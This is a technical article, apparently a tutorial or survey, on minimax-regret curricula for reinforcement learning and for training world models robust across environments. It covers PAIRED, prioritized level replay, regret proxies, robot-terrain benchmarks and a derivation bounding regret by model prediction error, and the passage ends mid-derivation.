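# Minimax-regret curricula for training world models that are robust across environments

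## World models, families of environments and regret

A world model is a learned simulator. It predicts what will follow from an agent's next action, given what the agent has observed and done so far, so the agent can practise in the simulator instead of the real environment. Researchers use world models mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and where real trials are often slow or dangerous. A world model's accuracy depends on the data it was trained on, and most useful agents have to work in more than one environment. A walking robot may have to cross both flat floors and steep hills, so someone has to decide how much data to collect on each.

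A curriculum is a rule for making that decision throughout training. A minimax-regret curriculum directs effort to the environment where the finished agent would fall furthest short of the best performance possible there. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) study a hard version of the problem, in which data is collected before the agent's task is specified.

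### Inside a world model

People use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which capture regularities in an internal representation but have no dynamics function to run. Only explicit models matter here, because training an agent inside a world model requires running the model forward.

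Rigter and colleagues define a world model as an encoder and a latent dynamics model. The encoder, q, compresses the history of observations and actions into a vector z, called the latent state. It needs the history because one observation is rarely enough. For example, a single camera frame shows where a robot's leg is, but not how fast it is swinging. If the encoder works well, z is Markovian, meaning that it holds all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The latent dynamics model, T̂, takes a latent state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state. Many designs add a decoder that turns latent states back into images, which helps with training and inspecting the model, but the agent can practise without images.

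The agent learns its policy, a rule that maps latent states to actions, from imagined rollouts. The training program encodes a stretch of stored real experience to get a starting state. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model samples the next latent state, a separate learned predictor assigns a reward, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps. The program then adjusts the policy to increase the reward from such rollouts. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, which starts every rollout from a state in the agent's own past experience. Its successor DreamerV2, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), generates no images at this stage, so it can run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor.

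Rigter and colleagues build on DreamerV2. They update the policy once every eight steps in the real environment, using 800 imagined rollouts of 15 steps each, or 1,500 imagined steps for each real one. This gives the policy a lot of practice from little real data, but the policy will also adapt to the world model's mistakes. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) work out how such errors affect the rewards an agent earns in *On Training in Imagination*. Because rollouts start from stored experience, the policy also gets little imagined practice on terrain that is scarce in the data.

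Timor and colleagues trace the idea to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which mixed real transitions with imagined ones. The modern form dates from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined an image compressor, a recurrent dynamics model and a small linear controller. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) follows later work through the Dreamer series to DayDreamer, which applied Dreamer to a physical robot. World models are now also used to train much larger agents. According to *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), video world models generate practice for robot policies that take in images and language, and learned website simulators do the same for browser agents, although policies trained on generated video are still affected by the video's drift over long rollouts.

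### Collecting data before the task is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent explores before it is given a reward function, whereas usually a designer specifies the reward first and it guides exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) sets out the protocol. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for some number of episodes and records states, actions and transitions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone.

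Accepting that handicap makes sense mostly because there are often several rewards, or the reward isn't settled yet. Designers tend to find a reward function by trial and error, as Jin and colleagues point out, and collecting new data for every attempt is wasteful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that must learn dozens of manipulation tasks and a regulator who wants to check a deployed system against several safety criteria after the data has been collected.

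Collecting data that works for any reward takes more episodes than learning for one known reward. For an environment with S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the tolerated shortfall from optimal. With a reward known in advance, on the order of SA/ε² is enough. (Both figures also grow with episode length.) The difference is a factor of S, but the same dataset then serves any number of reward functions. If one ignores the episode-length terms, rerunning an ordinary algorithm for each new reward takes just as many episodes once there are as many rewards as states. These theorems cover only environments small enough that one can list the states, which excludes anything that works from camera images, so they motivate the work on world models but don't guarantee its results.

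World models suit the reward-free setting because an environment's dynamics do not depend on the agent's task. For example, a hill pushes back on a robot's foot in the same way whatever the robot is trying to do. Oh makes this separation of dynamics from goals a main argument for having a world model. Once a task is given, Rigter and colleagues label the stored data with its rewards, fit a reward predictor to the labels, and train a policy entirely in imagination. Because they collect no more data, any errors the model still makes about steep hills after exploration remain while the policy trains.

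### A family of environments

Let θ denote the settings that vary from one environment to another. θ takes a value from a set Θ at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The next-state probabilities depend on θ as well as on the current state and action, while the available actions and the kind of observation are the same in every environment. Researchers who work on curricula often call a value of θ a level, as in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025).

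In the Terrain Walker domain of Rigter and colleagues, which serves as the example here, a simulated robot walks over randomly generated ground and observes the scene as images of 64 by 64 pixels. The parameter θ consists of an amplitude, from 0 to 1, which sets how high the bumps are, and a length scale, from 0.2 to 2, which sets how far they spread out. The terrain is steep when the amplitude is high and the length scale is low. A single world model covers all the terrains. Its encoder infers the terrain from the history, and each value of θ ends up with its own region of latent space, so what the model learns on one terrain can help on similar ones.

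The simplest way to choose θ is domain randomisation, which draws it from a fixed distribution, usually uniform, before every episode. This requires no judgement about which environments are hard, and it eventually covers all of them. But a uniform distribution gives every environment an equal share of the episodes, even though some may need more data than others. Flat ground is presumably quick to learn because much the same thing happens at every step, whereas a robot on jagged ground can slip and land in many different ways.

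Steep terrain also gets a small share of the training. Rigter and colleagues class terrain as most complex when its amplitude is at least 0.8 and its length scale is at most 0.4. A uniform draw meets both conditions about 2.2 per cent of the time (a fifth of one range times a ninth of the other), which is roughly 160,000 steps in a training run of 7.4 million.

Uniform sampling is also not neutral, because it depends on how the designer chose to parameterise the environments. If the designer had described terrain by the inverse of the length scale, in effect the number of bumps per metre, and sampled that uniformly, the same corner would have received 11 per cent of the episodes, five times as many, with no change to the terrain it contains. The block-pushing domains in the same work show how skewed the distribution can become. The sampler first draws a room size from 0 to 4, then a number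 of blocks from 0 up to the room size, uniformly each time. About 46 per cent of episodes therefore contain no blocks and only 4 per cent contain four, which is a strange allocation if the purpose is to learn how blocks move.

A curriculum that simply favours hard environments will also favour those where no agent could do well. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues pair random tasks with random levels, for example, most of the pairs are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. Extra episodes on these pairs teach the agent very little. A sensible curriculum therefore has to distinguish environments where the agent does badly from those where it does worse than it could.

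### Regret and minimax regret

Regret makes that distinction. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in environment θ, that is, the total reward it collects, with later rewards discounted. If π*<sub>θ</sub> is the best policy for θ, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - V(\pi, \theta).$$

An impossible level has a regret of zero for every policy, because the best policy earns nothing there either. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all environments is as small as possible:

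$$\pi^*_{\text{regret}} = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta).$$

Suppose the walker faces three terrains, with best possible returns of 10, 6 and 2, and we have two policies to choose between.

| | Flat | Rolling | Steep | Average | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 6 | 2 | | | |
| Policy A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 | 3 |
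| Policy B | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4.67 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, the two policies have the same average return, so averaging cannot separate them. B has the better average exactly when rolling terrain carries more than a third of the weight, but often nobody knows what the weights should be. The maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return, chooses A by 2 to 1. Both policies do worst on the steep terrain, where even a perfect policy earns only 2, so a one-point difference there decides the choice, and A's loss of half the available return on rolling terrain does not count. A's regrets are 1, 3 and 0, while B's are 2, 1 and 1. Minimax regret therefore chooses B, whose return is never more than 2 points below the best possible.

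Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1951. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recounts that Savage called the maximin rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead a decision maker to act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence there is. Manski finds that maximin commonly ignores trial results when used to choose between medical treatments, whereas minimax regret comes close to picking whichever treatment did better in the trial. Ignoring data seems a particularly bad defect in a rule for deciding what data to collect, since such a rule gives no reason to collect any. Minimax regret protects against the part of a poor result that comes from not knowing which environment one would face or how it works, and it does not require probabilities for the environments.

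Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because an option nobody would choose can change the choice between two others. In the walker example, suppose that 10 was only the best return on flat ground among the policies known so far, and someone now finds policy C, which earns 12 there and nothing anywhere else. C's largest regret is 6, so the criterion does not choose it. But A's largest regret stays at 3 while B's rises from 2 to 4, so the criterion switches from B to A. Chernoff thought this disqualified the criterion. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why, and that what matters is whether the switch harms anyone. He argues that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in every case. The objection has less force for robots if regret is measured against the best of all possible policies, because discovering a new policy does not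 change that benchmark.

A more practical worry is that regret is measured in points of return, and a point may not mean the same thing in every environment. B misses half of the available return on the steep terrain, and A misses half on the rolling terrain. Their largest regrets are therefore equal when measured as proportions, and no longer give a reason to prefer B.

Data must be collected long before there is a finished policy to judge, and computing time is limited. Rigter and colleagues allowed six days for each world model. Without a reward function, there is neither a return for the agent nor a best return to compare it against, so regret cannot be calculated directly. Curricula that start from a known reward can estimate regret from what the agent earns, while reward-free methods use the world model's estimated error instead. After each episode, whoever collects the data must choose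 the environment for the next one, with a fixed number of episodes and no reward to guide the choice.

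## Curricula that rely on a known reward: PAIRED and prioritized level replay

Most techniques in world model curricula come from work on an easier problem, in which the agent has a reward from the start and trains directly in the environments. Even there, nobody can compute regret exactly, because that would require already having the best policy for every environment. Each method therefore estimates regret from measurable quantities, and much of the research since 2020 concerns how good these estimates are.

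*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design (UED). A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm keeps choosing settings that suit the current policy. Domain randomisation is the simplest case, since it ignores the policy when choosing settings. An adversary can instead choose whatever environment gives the agent the lowest return, which turns the maximin rule into a training method. However, an adversary that is free to place walls will wall off the goal, and the agent then learns nothing.

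### PAIRED

The method that Dennis and colleagues propose instead is Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. It trains three networks together. A generator lays out an environment, and two agents then make several attempts at it: the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to train, and a second agent called the antagonist. If τ<sup>A</sup> and τ<sup>P</sup> stand for their attempts and U for the return of an attempt, the estimated regret is

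$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = \max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\right],$$

the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. Training pushes the generator and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

A walled-off goal now gives the generator no reward, because both agents score zero. The generator's reward is highest in environments that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the generator does best by choosing the easiest such environment, where the antagonist's return is highest. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the easy layouts, the generator has to produce harder ones, which creates a curriculum without anyone ranking the environments by difficulty.

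At a Nash equilibrium of this three-way game, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the generator and antagonist also cannot gain by changing their strategies together, the protagonist is playing a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as one player, which leaves a two-player game where the payoff is regret and one side's gain is the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes the largest possible regret.

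Another theorem applies when every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and the gap in return between the two is larger than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too. Failing in a solvable environment gives a regret of at least the gap, whereas succeeding with a lower return than possible gives a regret of at most the spread, so a policy's largest regret comes from any avoidable failures it has. Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

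In tests on human-designed mazes it had never seen, PAIRED's protagonist solved 40 per cent of trials in one called Labyrinth and 18 per cent in another called Maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved none in either, and agents trained against the maximin adversary solved 10 per cent in Labyrinth and none in Maze. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

PAIRED underestimates regret whenever the antagonist falls short of the best possible policy. If both agents immediately fall over on the steep terrain of the earlier example, where the best possible return is 2, the estimated regret is zero and the true regret is 2. Training a better antagonist helps, but it takes many more episodes. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, on a fixed budget, estimating regret more accurately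 in each environment means estimating it in fewer environments.

### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) replaces PAIRED's antagonist and trained generator with an ordinary random level generator and a replay buffer. The algorithm, known as PLR, stores the levels the agent has visited and scores each by how much the agent might still learn from it. Before every episode, it randomly chooses whether to give the agent a new level or replay an old one.

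The score comes from the temporal-difference error. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it will collect from state s onwards, and after each step it can compare that estimate with what happened:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r is the reward and γ the discount on later rewards. PLR adds up the errors from each step t to the end of the episode:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

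The total A<sub>t</sub> measures how much better or worse the episode went after step t than the agent expected, with λ setting how quickly later errors fade. The score of level i is the average size of these totals over an episode of T steps:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |A_t|.$$

The idea is that errors are largest on levels the agent has just begun to solve. They stay small on levels it always solves, and also on levels it always fails, because there it correctly expects to fail.

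To choose a level for replay, PLR sorts the scores and uses only their ranks. It also gives some weight to staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last visited the level:

$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

Here c is the current episode number, C<sub>i</sub> is the episode in which the agent last played level i, and ρ is the share of draws based on staleness. PLR includes the staleness term because a level's score describes the agent as it was when it last played that level, which may have been thousands of episodes ago. In the experiments, PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both the score and staleness terms. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same scheme to draw levels from its replay buffer.

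The parameter β sets how strongly sampling favours the top-ranked levels. At the chosen value of 0.1, the second-ranked level has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, so about 99.9 per cent of score-based draws go to whichever level currently ranks first. The agent still moves between levels because each visit updates the level's score and a tenth of all draws are based on staleness. Jiang and colleagues report that always replaying the top-scoring level tended to do worse, although by this formula the two rules are almost the same.

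Procgen is a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. With 200 training levels per game, PLR achieved average returns on unseen levels 28 per cent higher than uniform sampling did, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the games. In a set of grid-world puzzles, PLR with 6,000 training levels outperformed uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion available. PLR gradually replayed harder puzzles more often, although it had no information about their difficulty.

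Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) connected PLR to minimax regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They replaced PLR's score with an estimate of regret and trained the agent only on replayed levels. In this robust variant, the agent plays a new level only so that the algorithm can score it.

There is a theoretical argument for throwing away data. Suppose a fraction q of the training episodes come from the random generator and the rest from a teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret. If returns lie between B<sup>−</sup> and B<sup>+</sup>, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2q(B<sup>+</sup> − B<sup>−</sup>) of the smallest achievable. When q is one half, the bound is trivial because regret can never exceed B<sup>+</sup> − B<sup>−</sup>. When q is zero, the agent plays a minimax-regret policy. As with PAIRED, the result assumes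 an equilibrium and a teacher that knows the true regret.

In a car-racing simulator, the robust variant also did better than the original on 20 unseen tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did badly in the same simulator. Its generator settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on easy ones. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on the robust variant by making small random edits to high-scoring levels, so it doesn't depend on the random generator for every hard level.

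### What the regret proxies measure

The robust variant needed a better stand-in for regret than the size of the errors, since a large error may just as well mean that the agent did worse than it expected. Jiang and colleagues offered two in the 2021 paper. Positive value loss (PVL) keeps only the pleasant surprises, the totals A<sub>t</sub> that are above zero:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(A_t, 0).$$

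Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R<sub>max</sub>, in place of the unknown best return:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

All of these scores require a reward. The temporal-difference error contains r, R<sub>max</sub> is a sum of rewards, and V is a network trained on rewards. If every reward were zero, a correctly trained V would also be zero, and every level would score zero however strange its physics.

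Even with a reward, the scores can be wrong. Suppose there are four levels where reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, with no discounting (γ = λ = 1). For simplicity, suppose also that the agent's value estimate stays the same throughout an episode.

| Level | Success rate | Value estimate | True regret | Error size (original PLR) | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
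| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always solved, undervalued | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The level with the most regret scores zero on every measure, as does the impossible level. PVL ranks a level that the agent has mastered above the level it solves half the time, only because the value estimate for the mastered level is too low.

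Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found much the same in a real training run. Their test bed, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal using only range readings from a laser scanner. They took an agent trained with PLR and gathered 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate. With a reward like the one in the table, regret on a solvable level is 1 minus the success rate, so MaxMC tended to rise as regret fell. PVL was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as ones the agent was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't judge how well it is doing.

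Sampling for Learnability (SFL) instead scores levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The factor p is the chance of a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. SFL periodically tries the current policy on random levels (5,000 by default) and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels. On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success, but SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on the levels each method found hardest. With several robots, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomisation.

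Rutherford and colleagues also ran their algorithm with 1 − p as the score, which is very close to true regret when every level is solvable. This version matched SFL when it chose only from solvable levels, but when it chose from all levels, it favoured impossible ones and did badly. These results suggest that minimax regret is a good target if hard levels can be told apart from impossible ones, which is difficult in practice.

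Learnability avoids that problem by giving up on worst-case regret. A level that the agent solves 5 per cent of the time gets the same score as one it solves 95 per cent of the time, though the regrets are 0.95 and 0.05. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* raises the related objection that feasible levels the agent hasn't yet solved score zero. SFL relies on practice on moderately hard levels to eventually enable the agent to solve them. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

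These curricula can fail when the hard levels need a skill that the others don't teach. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) built mazes that contain a key and a locked door. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a small fraction of random mazes, so the agent can usually ignore both. On test mazes that all required the key, PLR did extremely poorly with either PVL or MaxMC as its regret estimate, and SFL also did poorly.

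Their own proxy, maximised negative advantage, looks for episodes in which the agent had a good chance and wasted it. Let G<sub>t</sub><sup>(k)</sup> be the reward collected in the k steps after time t plus the discounted value estimate of the state reached. The basic quantity is

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n} G_t^{(k)} - G_t^{(n)},$$

the agent's best prospects at any point in the stretch minus its prospects at the end. The proxy averages this over different values of n and t. In a deterministic environment with exact value estimates there is a good justification for it, because some policy could repeat the agent's actions up to the best moment and then carry on as the agent normally would. The best return is therefore at least as high as those prospects, and comparing them with the current policy's value at the start gives a lower bound on regret. But real value estimates can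 be too optimistic, and an impossible level might then score highly, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. With this proxy PLR became the best of the existing methods on the key mazes, over eight runs. The row for the level that is solvable but never yet solved would still read zero.

The quality of V also changes during training. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, followed PLR over 2 billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, PVL stayed high on levels that the agent seldom solved, while the value estimates became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad. Without changing the curriculum, they then stabilised the learner by limiting the size of the network's weights and training V as a classifier over ranges of return. PLR,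 SFL and ACCEL all improved, and so did domain randomisation. They don't claim to have shown the cause of the decline, but the result makes it hard to judge a proxy separately from the network that computes it.

### Fourteen curricula on walking robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested curricula in a setting much closer to Terrain Walker. They trained five simulated four-legged robots on terrain with eight adjustable parameters, including slope, stair height and gap width. They compared fourteen curricula, using the same learning algorithm and number of environment steps for each, and ran each combination of robot and curriculum five times, for a total of 350 runs. A robot succeeds if it covers a set distance without falling.

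The table gives success rates, in per cent, for two of the robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "held-out" means structured terrain, such as regular staircases and trenches, that no method trained on.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
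| Domain randomisation, easy terrain only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Promotion by success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On Go1's random terrain, robust PLR improves on domain randomisation by 11 points. Shrinking the terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty, with no scores and no buffer, improves on it by 27. Part of that gain comes from the test terrain being fairly easy, but uniform sampling didn't reach the leading group even when tested at full difficulty, on the kind of terrain it had trained on. So some of the gains that earlier work attributed to level selection may come from starting on easy terrain, as ACCEL, for instance, also does.

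The curricula compare better in the held-out columns. On Barkour, training on easy terrain alone gives 28.3 per cent, while PLR with learnability reaches 45.2 per cent. Choosing levels carefully seems to matter most when the robot faces something new, which is what a minimax-regret curriculum is meant to prepare it for.

The most consistent method was the simplest adaptive one, a rule that Gilewicz and colleagues adapted from standard practice with legged robots. It makes a patch of terrain one step harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and one step easier when they barely move. This method was in the leading group in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test set, compared with 11 for ACCEL, one for PAIRED and none for domain randomisation over the full range. PAIRED also took almost twice as much computing time as the methods outside its family. The ranking is tentative because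 Go1 and Barkour were still improving when they reached the limit of a billion steps, and on a fifth robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, all fourteen methods finished within 4 points of each other on the easier random terrain.

### Adding prediction error to the score

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, bring in a quantity that contains no reward. They start by splitting the regret of taking action a in state s into three parts:

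$$V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \left[V^*(s) - \hat{V}^*(s)\right] + \left[r(s,a^*) - r(s,a)\right] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}(\cdot|s,a^*)}[\hat{V}^*(s'')] - \mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot|s,a)}[V^{\pi}(s')]\right).$$

V* is the best achievable value, Q<sup>π</sup> is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's policy, and a* is the best action. P is how the environment really behaves, P̂ is a learned prediction of it, and a hat on V* marks a learned estimate. The right-hand side adds the error in the value estimate, the immediate reward the agent gave up, and the difference in what follows. Cho and colleagues argue that PVL captures only the error in the value estimate. The difference in what follows also depends on how far P̂ is from P, so they train a network to predict the next state and add its average loss to the score:

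$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t),$$

with α setting the balance. They prove that the prediction loss is an upper bound on the contribution that inaccurate dynamics make to the final term. A low loss therefore rules out a large contribution, but a high loss doesn't establish one. A robot may be unable to predict how leaves will blow across a path and still walk along it perfectly well.

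TRACED also favours levels that help the agent learn others. Its co-learnability term measures how much estimated regret falls on the levels replayed next after the agent trains on a given level. The rest of the procedure follows ACCEL. After 10,000 policy updates each, TRACED solved 22 per cent more than ACCEL, in relative terms, on 12 unseen mazes, and took about 6 per cent longer to run. It also did better than ACCEL with 20,000 updates, in about half the time (13.8 hours against 26.6). By removing parts of the method, Cho and colleagues found that the prediction loss made the curriculum harder sooner and that adding co-learnability helped further.

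Prediction loss is a somewhat indirect signal in this setting because the agent learns from real episodes and doesn't use the predictor to practise. A high loss is at most a sign that the level is unfamiliar. An agent that trains inside a world model adapts to the model's mistakes, so there is a much stronger reason to include prediction loss in the score.

### Replay inside a frozen world model

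In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combine a curriculum with a world model, but they do not use the curriculum to choose what data to collect. They start with a fixed dataset for each of seven Procgen games, containing a million transitions from 200 training levels, recorded from expert, mediocre and random players. On this data they train a diffusion model, which generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random one, and separate networks that predict the reward and the end of the episode. They then freeze these models and train the agent only on experience that the models generate.

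Since there is no level generator to control, PLR's buffer holds starting points. Each entry is a state from the dataset together with a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. Half the time the agent starts from a random state with a random length, and half the time it replays an entry with a high score:

$$\text{score}(s_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(\delta_t^{+} + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}^{+} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}^{+} + \dots\right),$$

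where δ<sup>+</sup> is the error if it is positive and zero otherwise. This differs slightly from PVL, because it discards each negative error before summing. A pleasant surprise followed by an equal disappointment still counts.

The curriculum raised average returns over three runs on unseen levels in every game, compared with the same world model using random starting points and lengths.

| | CoinRun | Ninja | Jumper | Maze | CaveFlyer | Heist | Miner |
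|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random imagined episodes | 5.36 | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 2.19 | 4.55 |
| Imagined Autocurricula | 6.20 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 5.61 |

The gains range from 16 per cent in CoinRun to 41 per cent in Jumper. The comparison changes both the starting states and the episode length, so it isn't clear how much of the gains comes from each. In CoinRun, the curriculum shifted towards longer episodes after about 4 million steps.

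The curriculum here chooses what the agent practises, but the world model receives no new data, so its mistakes remain however often the agent runs into them. The score could even steer the agent toward these mistakes, because a glitch that gives undeserved reward produces the positive errors that the score adds up. Correcting the model requires more data from the real environments. To choose among those environments before anyone has specified a task, a curriculum needs a score that doesn't use r, V or R<sub>max</sub>.

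## Setting the objective without a reward: from worst-case regret to worst-case model error

Because there is no policy to judge during data collection, Rigter and colleagues call a world model robust if a policy trained in it has low regret in whatever environment and task come up later. They prove that this regret is at most a fixed multiple of the model's prediction error. Measuring that error doesn't require a reward, so a curriculum can try to reduce the largest prediction error instead of the largest regret.

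### The reward-free minimax regret problem

Suppose a reward function R pays the agent between 0 and 1 for each action it takes in each state. Let V(π, θ, R) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment θ under that reward, and let V̂(π, θ, R) be its expected return inside the world model. For each θ and R, let π* be the policy that is best in the real environment and π̂ the policy that is best in the world model. The agent will end up using π̂, so the reward-free minimax regret problem is to find the world model W that makes the largest regret of π̂ as small as possible:

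$$W^* = \arg\min_W \max_{\theta, R} \left[V(\pi^*, \theta, R) - V(\hat{\pi}, \theta, R)\right].$$

The ordinary minimax-regret problem minimizes over policies and maximizes over environments. This version minimizes over world models and maximizes over both environments and rewards, as if an adversary could inspect the finished model and then choose the environment and task for which it is least adequate.

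Taking the maximum over rewards as well as environments changes which environments are useful for training. A maze with a walled-off goal is impossible only when the task is to reach that goal. Another task might reward the agent for standing in a far corner, and a model that has the walls in the wrong place could then make the agent miss much of that reward. A reward-free curriculum therefore doesn't have to distinguish hard environments from impossible ones, which was the main difficulty with the regret proxies.

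One of the two assumptions Rigter and colleagues make is that π̂, the optimal policy inside the model, can be found for any reward and environment. They argue that this is reasonable because the model can generate unlimited training data, though they acknowledge that training won't find the exact optimum. The assumption is fairly harmless because if the trained policy falls short of the model's optimum by some amount, the bound on regret grows by at most that amount.

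They also assume that the encoder can turn any history into a Markovian latent state z, so that there is a true latent dynamics function T under which every policy gets exactly the return it would get in the real environment. T is unknown, but if it exists, all of the model's error comes from the difference between T and the learned dynamics T̂.

This second assumption in effect requires the history to reveal θ wherever θ affects the next step, because the same T is used for every environment. Suppose two floors differ only in how slippery they are, and the robot has not yet taken a step. The histories are identical, so the encoder gives both floors the same z, and no single T can correctly predict what happens next on both.

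### From regret to prediction error

The proof uses the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality.

Start one policy in the same latent state z<sub>0</sub> under both T and T̂. The immediate reward is the same in both cases, so any difference in return comes from where the agent lands next. Averaging over the policy's choice of action, and writing z′ for the next state,

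$$\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}[\hat{V}(z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}[V(z')]\right).$$

Adding and subtracting the expected value of V under T̂ splits this into two parts:

$$\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}\left[\hat{V}(z') - V(z')\right] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}[V(z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}[V(z')]\right).$$

The part in round brackets is the effect of one wrong prediction if everything afterwards went as it does in reality. The part in square brackets is the original difference, moved one step later, so it can be split in the same way, and so on at every later step. This leaves a discounted sum of the effects of single wrong predictions:

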